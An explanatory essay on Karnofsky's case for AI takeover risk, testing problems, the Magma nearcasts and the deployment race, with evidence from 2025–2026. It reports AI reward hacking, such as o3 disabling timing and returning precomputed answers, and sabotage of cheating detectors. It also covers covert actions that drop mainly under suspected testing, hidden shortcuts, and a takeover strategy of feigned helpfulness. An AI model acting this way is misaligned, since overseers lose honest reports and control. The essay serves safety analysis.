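In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, Karnofsky argued that if companies build very powerful AI with methods like those of 2022, and take no specific precautions, disaster is likely (a chance above 50%). He used "aim" in the sense that the chess computer Deep Blue aimed for checkmate, by calculating which moves would lead there, without needing feelings or desires.

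The argument starts from how companies train AI. A system tries something, receives a rating and adjusts itself to do more of what earned a good rating. After enough attempts it performs well, but nobody really knows how. Karnofsky also assumed that competition would lead companies to train increasingly autonomous and ambitious systems.

The people who rate an AI's answers are sometimes wrong. Karnofsky once wrote that relations between men and women were bad before agriculture. Suppose he was mistaken, and an AI in training correctly tells him so. If he marks that answer as bad and rewards the AI for agreeing with him, he trains it to say what he believes instead of what is true.

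The system might learn to answer honestly, or it might learn to work out what the judge believes and give the answer the judge will like. Pleasing the judge does just as well as honesty when the judge is right and better when the judge is wrong, so over time training favours it. Having a panel check some of the answers more carefully only rewards answers that fool the panel. Karnofsky gave an early example of a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding something.

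Karnofsky doubted that honesty is a simpler rule than "do whatever gets rewarded", as a critic could claim in arguing that training would find honesty first. Many questions involve values and judgement, and people really want an AI to act as they would wish if they understood everything it could see. He thought this might be harder to learn than seeking reward.

Karnofsky then argued that training could give an AI aims its developers did not intend. Evolution "rewarded" humans for having children, but many humans pursue status or pleasure and use birth control. Similarly, an AI that companies reward for useful inventions might end up aiming for something that merely went along with the reward, such as power or a digital record of human approval. Its behaviour in training would not reveal this, because a capable system with almost any ambitious aim would do best by looking helpful until it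 had other options.

The last step in the argument is that such a system would try to take control. Whatever its aim, it will probably do better if nobody can switch it off, and better still if it controls the world. Karnofsky admitted that some aims are exceptions, like sitting in a chair for five minutes or winning a chess title fairly. He suggested that training might remove these exceptions. An AI whose only aim is to double its computing power would stop being useful once it had done so, and its developers would replace it. After many rounds, the remaining systems would have aims that are very hard to satisfy. Even so, he found this part of the argument less convincing than the rest.

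Grace's objections are strongest here. She accepted that customers will want AI that pursues goals, but argued that an AI can do this without using every available means to bring about one outcome. It might plan and forecast for Walmart much as a good employee would, without considering whether to seize the world's resources for Walmart. If more single-minded systems tend to cause trouble, customers have a reason to avoid them. Many goals are also short-term, and someone who cares only about winning their current chess game has no use for a ten-year plan.

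Grace also doubted that small errors in an AI's values would be disastrous. Image generators learn what human faces look like from examples, and they rarely leave out the nose. If an AI learned human values equally well, its values might differ from any particular person's no more than other people's do. But she made an exception for a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the values its developers want, since its real values could be almost anything. Karnofsky feared this case, so they disagree largely about how often training produces such systems.

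### Four problems with testing

Car makers can crash a few cars and learn fairly reliably what will happen on the road. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Karnofsky gave four reasons why this approach might fail for AI:

- The Lance Armstrong problem. Armstrong won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean, but he was hiding his use of drugs. If an AI deceives people less often after extra training, it may have become more honest, or it may have become better at avoiding detection.
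- The King Lear problem. Lear's daughters flattered him while he was dividing up his kingdom and turned on him once they had power. An AI might behave well while humans can still correct it and differently when they cannot, and nobody can safely run that test.
- The lab mice problem. Researchers who study medicine on mice can learn only so much about people. In 2022 AI systems were not capable enough to show the kinds of deception that researchers most wanted to study.
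- The first contact problem. Planning for AI far more capable than humans is like planning to meet extraterrestrials. For example, such systems might cooperate so well that using one to supervise another would be hopeless.

The first two problems differ in whether the AI is already misbehaving. Armstrong was cheating throughout, while Lear's daughters had no reason to show their contempt until he gave up the throne. A perfect method of catching bad behaviour would solve the first problem but leave much of the second. Karnofsky considered the lab mice problem temporary, but worried that by the time it disappeared, companies would be copying and improving AI too quickly for researchers to take much advantage. He was not confident either way about the first contact problem. MIRI (2023) published a response to a draft of the post, which led to a longer exchange with Karnofsky. MIRI is a research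 institute whose head at the time thought the danger from vastly superhuman AI was extremely likely.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Karnofsky imagined an AI that is supposed to make a website faster and instead falsifies its loading time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a close match in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, OpenAI's o3 model had to speed up a program. It found the correct answer that the scoring software had already computed, returned that, and disabled part of the timing. It cheated in about 30% of attempts on a set of AI research tasks where it could see how the scoring worked, and in less than 1% on a larger set of other tasks. When METR described this kind of cheating to o3 and asked whether it matched what the user wanted, the model answered no all ten times, so the cheating did not come from simple confusion about the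 task. This is good evidence that training can reward the wrong behaviour, but the cheating ended with the task, which makes it poor evidence of long-term aims.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a link between the two in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in tests unrelated to its training. When the researchers asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12% of cases. Because they had taught it the tricks, we can't infer from this figure how often ordinary training has the same effect. The result is still evidence that bad habits may not stay confined to the tasks where a model learned them.

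In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and a group of humans scored 0.92. The result shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted.

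In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, Schoen and colleagues trained o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But after training, the model's written reasoning mentioned more often that the situation might be a test. When the researchers varied this awareness, the model took fewer covert actions the more its reasoning treated the situation as a test. Part of the improvement may therefore exist only in tests. This closely matches the Lance Armstrong problem that Karnofsky described, although the model still took few covert actions and the experiment does not show that it was protecting a hidden plan.

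These researchers could partly see what was happening because current models write out their reasoning before they act. "Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely" (Google, October 2026) gives an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but this did not mean it took fewer. The share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. This is a small-scale example of an effect Karnofsky had predicted, that punishing deception would partly teach AI to avoid deception that people might notice. The effect does not require any intention to conceal, since a penalty on certain words makes those words rarer whatever the reason for them.

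Google also reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The first result is reassuring about the situations Google tested, but it is weaker evidence about the King Lear problem, because no safe test can give a model a real chance to take control from humans.

### How hard a takeover would be

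Karnofsky returned to takeover in his July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He guessed that many of the obstacles for AI systems would be in coordinating with each other, especially across companies. In 2022 he had assumed they would manage to coordinate. He still thought humans would be in great trouble if almost all AI systems were trying to take over, even for different reasons. But he now paid more attention to the early period, when AI is only about as capable as people. If humans can make a takeover nearly impossible at that stage, they may be able to get useful work out of AI and be better prepared for what comes later.

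He also described a strategy that involves no fighting, in which a misaligned AI is as helpful, honest and harmless as possible and waits. People would come to trust it, let it write everyone's code, put it in charge of more and more, and make it more capable without being prompted. By the time it acted, the outcome might already be settled. Researchers might find some signs of deception inside the model, but Karnofsky doubted that these would convince many people if the AI had never done anything wrong.

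## Nearcasting: how to align and deploy AI that arrives soon

If AI might be able to defeat humanity, and tests might not reveal the danger in time, the companies building it need a plan. Karnofsky tried to work one out in a series of forum posts that began in August 2022, and in December he published shorter versions on the blog.

### What nearcasting is

Nearcasting means answering strategic questions about transformative AI on the assumption that it arrives soon, in a world much like today's. Karnofsky adapted the word from "nowcasting", which estimates who would win an election if people voted today. He wasn't predicting that transformative AI was about to arrive. His summary of biological anchors reached a 50% chance only around 2055, so he was planning for a case he thought less likely than not.

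Karnofsky had several reasons for nearcasting. A scenario close to the present is easier to picture in detail, and once you know what you would do in it, you can ask how a later arrival would change the answer. If AI does come soon, people will have little time to react, so thinking done in advance will be especially valuable. Researchers could also repeat the exercise as the world changes and learn from how their conclusions shift. He didn't claim this was even a good way to learn, but he knew of few others in this field.

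Karnofsky conceded that people may be bad at reasoning about imaginary futures, and that most impressive human knowledge relies on observation and experiment. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. Nearcasting also assumes that the world is still ordinary when transformative AI is a year away, which implies a very abrupt change, more abrupt than he expected. He accepted this distortion because one big decision is easier to analyse than a long series of small ones, each about releasing a system slightly more capable and more dangerous than the last.

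### The Magma scenario

The nearcasts follow Magma, an imaginary AI company that Karnofsky took from Ajeya Cotra's analysis of how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. Magma has good reason to think it can build transformative AI within a year. It trains its models with human feedback on diverse tasks, which means people rate the AI's work on many kinds of tasks.

Karnofsky also assumed that Magma can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months without a competitor releasing a similar but less safe one, either because it is well ahead or because its closest rivals are equally careful. This assumption makes the problem much easier. In the 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin spoke of perhaps five top companies, and a long lead is hard to keep with that many competitors.

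Magma wants its AI to have four properties:

- Value-alignment. The AI pursues what people would want if they fully understood its actions and reasoning.
- Honesty. It tells people what it really believes.
- Corrigibility. People can correct its aims.
- Legibility. People can easily follow its reasoning.

The last three are partly a safeguard against failure on the first. If an AI has somewhat wrong aims but admits what it is doing and accepts correction, the company may still be able to use it safely.

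To get there, Magma tries to make its rewards accurate, so that it rewards only behaviour it would still approve of if it fully understood what the AI was doing. It looks for unfamiliar situations in which the AI behaves badly and trains the AI to behave better in them. It searches its computers and procedures for weaknesses that a misaligned AI could exploit by hacking or by manipulating staff. It also tests its models throughout, for example by giving one an apparent chance to seize control of a simulated environment.

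Karnofsky didn't know whether this would work. He had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%.

### Three hopes for alignment

Karnofsky gave a plain-language version of the alignment plan on 15 December in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*. It starts from another of Cotra's ideas, an analogy in which an eight-year-old inherits a $1 trillion company and must hire an adult to run it, judging applicants only by an interview or a work trial. Some applicants want to help, some want to please the child for now, and some want the money. The child can't easily tell them apart, and humans may be in the same position with very capable AI.

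One hope is that researchers could see what a model is aiming for instead of inferring it from behaviour. At the least, they might detect that a model's internal beliefs contradict its statements. More ambitiously, they might trace its reasoning in detail or edit its aims directly. Karnofsky expected the basic version to succeed if transformative AI was several decades away, and gave it about even odds if it was less than ten years away. The main danger is that developers who penalise models with suspicious internals could end up with models whose internals only look safe. Karnofsky thought safe-looking internals were harder for an AI to fake than good behaviour.

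Researchers have since had some success with the basic version. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated judges used in training would rate highly, and to hide this aim. They asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong. Three teams could study its internals and its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams also had the training data, so the result doesn't show that studying the internals alone would have been enough.

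A second hope is to limit what the AI wants or knows. Developers could train it to write the code a particular person would write, instead of whatever code best achieves a goal. They could also give it only short-term aims, or keep it ignorant of human psychology. Systems like these might do enough safety research to make stronger ones safe. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky suggested that even a few months with AI of roughly human ability could yield millions of person-years of work. But AI without such limits will probably be more capable eventually, so a company in a race has a reason to drop the limits. The plan also fails if developers use the limited systems mainly to speed up research on more powerful AI.

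The third hope is that AI systems can check one another. An auditor rewarded for exposing flaws has different incentives from the system it audits, and deceiving it might be like trying to deceive a copy of yourself. This could fail if the systems cooperate against humans, or if their arguments become too complicated for a human to judge.

Two readers wrote a long joint reply to the alignment nearcast on the EA Forum. They were more pessimistic than Karnofsky about judging debates between AI systems, because a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to find. One of them also doubted that AI limited to small, checkable steps could do the most advanced work, since a million chess players rated 1500 could not together beat one rated 2800.

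Their most detailed objection concerned deterrence. Karnofsky had argued that even a small increase in the chance of catching deception could make it much less worthwhile, especially if Magma punished hard-to-detect deception very heavily. Suppose a good rating is worth one point. If supervisors catch half of all deceptive acts, a penalty of just over one point makes deception lose points on average. If they catch only 5%, the penalty must exceed 19 points. But a supervisor who believes the rate is 50% when it is 5% will set the penalty far too low. With the larger penalty, honest work also loses points on average if supervisors wrongly punish more than 5% of it, and the AI then does best by doing nothing. Magma therefore needs to know how good its detection is and must make very few false accusations, which is hard when the AI is more capable than its supervisors.

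The two readers put Magma's chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56%, both compatible with Karnofsky's range. They disagreed with him more about the value of extra effort, which he thought could be crucial. They guessed that doubling the work on reducing risk would change the risk by only 3% and 0.4% in relative terms. If that is right, persuading companies to try harder with existing methods would achieve little, and safety depends mostly on luck or new ideas.

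### Racing through a minefield

Karnofsky thought all three hopes could fail if AI quickly became far more capable and too strange for humans to follow. He thought the most likely cause would be people choosing to move too fast. He covered this issue, the deployment problem, in a September nearcast and in a blog post on 22 December that compared it to racing through a minefield. Every runner wants to be ahead, but anyone who moves too quickly may set off a mine big enough to kill them all.

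The case for caution is that Magma could cause a catastrophe by releasing AI whose aims it has misjudged. Making AI safe enough to sell may also take much less work than making it safe once it has a chance to take control, so profits are a poor guide to whether a company has done enough. The case for speed is that if careful companies stop, careless ones will have the most powerful systems. Safe AI could also protect people from dangerous AI by finding and patching security holes, or by competing with it for money and allies. In theory, Magma should release a system when waiting is riskier than going ahead. Karnofsky warned that companies would find it easy to believe their own systems were the safer ones.

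He added a second imaginary body, an international AI agency that tracks projects and tries to stop dangerous ones. It could be anything from a private nonprofit to an organisation backed by treaty. Besides alignment work, he proposed several measures for the agency, companies and governments:

- Threat assessment. Developers study how dangerous their systems are and show others what they find, for example by deliberately training a model to behave badly in a controlled setting. Evidence of danger could persuade others to slow down, and evidence of safety would let careful companies move with more confidence.
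- Avoiding races. Companies make deals, from sharing safety research to merging or holding shares in each other. Such deals would need careful design to comply with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
- Selective sharing of information. Safety methods should spread widely. Demonstrations of impressive abilities might go only to careful parties, because they could also encourage careless ones to race. Nobody else should get a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, since a thief could use them to run the AI.
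- Standards and monitoring. Experts develop tests for dangerous AI, and leading companies promise not to build or release systems that fail. Newer companies feel pressure to do the same, and governments eventually turn the promises into regulations and treaties.
- Defensive deployment. Once a system is safe enough, its developer releases it quickly so that it can help with everything else on this list.

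If none of this stops a dangerous project, Karnofsky thought governments might have to use cyberattacks or the threat of military force. As a last resort, Magma might release a system with a real chance of causing catastrophe because a rival's system would be worse. In 2022 he didn't want heavy regulation, and thought people should first work out how to monitor projects and judge the danger. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, he named four main parts of the plan: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and information security.

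The coauthored reply suggested that careful companies should agree to release whichever system is best aligned, no matter who built it. Suppose one company starts with a 10% chance of building a well-aligned AI and another with a 4% chance. If the first company's tests lower its estimate for its own system below 4%, it should prefer to let the other try. The agreement would help only if the tests were reliable and the first company could accept losing to the other.

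Others doubted that anyone would carry out such a plan. One LessWrong reader, despairing that governments could hardly manage competent monitoring, suggested building better institutions first. Karnofsky was sympathetic but thought this would probably take too long. Another reader asked how a company would know when to pause. Karnofsky replied that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to decide, but that a pause would be more likely in practice if companies prepared for it.

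### What companies have done since

These posts had some documented influence. An alignment researcher told a conference audience that a talk on the subject borrowed heavily from the deployment nearcast. Other developments resemble Karnofsky's proposals, but that doesn't show he caused them.

The path Karnofsky sketched for standards began much as he had hoped. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 that tied precautions to the results of tests for dangerous abilities, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 companies promised to produce similar frameworks. But he had also expected companies to find it hard to go back on such promises, and withdrawing them has turned out to be easier than he assumed. His example was Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Google dropped in February 2025. A year later, the policy revision he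 led at Anthropic removed a commitment not to proceed where that would be dangerous.

Fortune (2026) reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently paused training. Some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter prompted by a wave of incidents with rogue AI. In it, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta asked the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. Karnofsky wanted Magma to be able to decide to slow down, but he hoped companies would prepare for such decisions in advance. Roon, a popular commentator on AI, likewise wanted the next pause to be proactive.

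In June 2026, Anthropic suggested something closer to Karnofsky's international agency, a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements for nuclear missiles. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* (2026), the company said that the leading developers would need to take part and have a credible way to show they had slowed, but it gave few details. Karnofsky's agency would track every major project in the world and, ideally, be able to shut down the dangerous ones.

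### Is the race a coordination failure?

In 2022 Karnofsky illustrated a race with two companies that would both prefer to go slowly but fear that the other will get there first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither raced. In the 80,000 Hours interview published in October 2025, he said this dilemma explains almost nothing about the real race.

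He argued that too many of the people involved don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance at enormous success. If Anthropic withdrew, these people would be delighted and would find it easier to recruit others who want to win. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expected progress to slow only slightly, mainly because fewer people would be working on it. He therefore rejected the charge that working for a company in the race is inherently wrong. If tigers attack you in the wilderness and you fight back, he said, you haven't betrayed a partner in a prisoner's dilemma. In his view, a leading company can also do things outsiders can't, such as developing cheap safety measures for competitors to copy and trying out policies that regulators could later require. His financial interest in this conclusion is a reason to examine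 the argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

Wiblin answered that the dilemma might still partly hold. With one major rival gone, the remaining companies might feel less pressure and take fewer risks, if only to avoid embarrassment from a rushed release. Karnofsky didn't think this would be the main effect.

Events in 2026 gave Wiblin's side some support. In June Anthropic said that having the option to pause would be good for the world, while OpenAI argued that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed "Pacing the Frontier", and both companies endorsed the letter within hours, according to Fortune. People who ask for a shared way to slow down sound much more like the two reluctant companies of 2022 than like Karnofsky's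 tigers.

But a company can call for a slowdown without wanting one. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The letter is also weak evidence about companies whose leaders didn't endorse it. Probably some developers would slow down if the others did and some would not. An agreement among those willing to slow down would therefore help, but it would leave the rest free to catch up.

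Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that the only way to be really confident of safety is to end the race and make everyone follow the same rules, which requires governments. This remedy is the same whichever group is larger, so the disagreement matters more for what a company should do before such rules exist. If most rivals are keen to race, a company that slows down alone mostly gives up its place to them, but if many are reluctant, its restraint might make it easier for them to slow down too.
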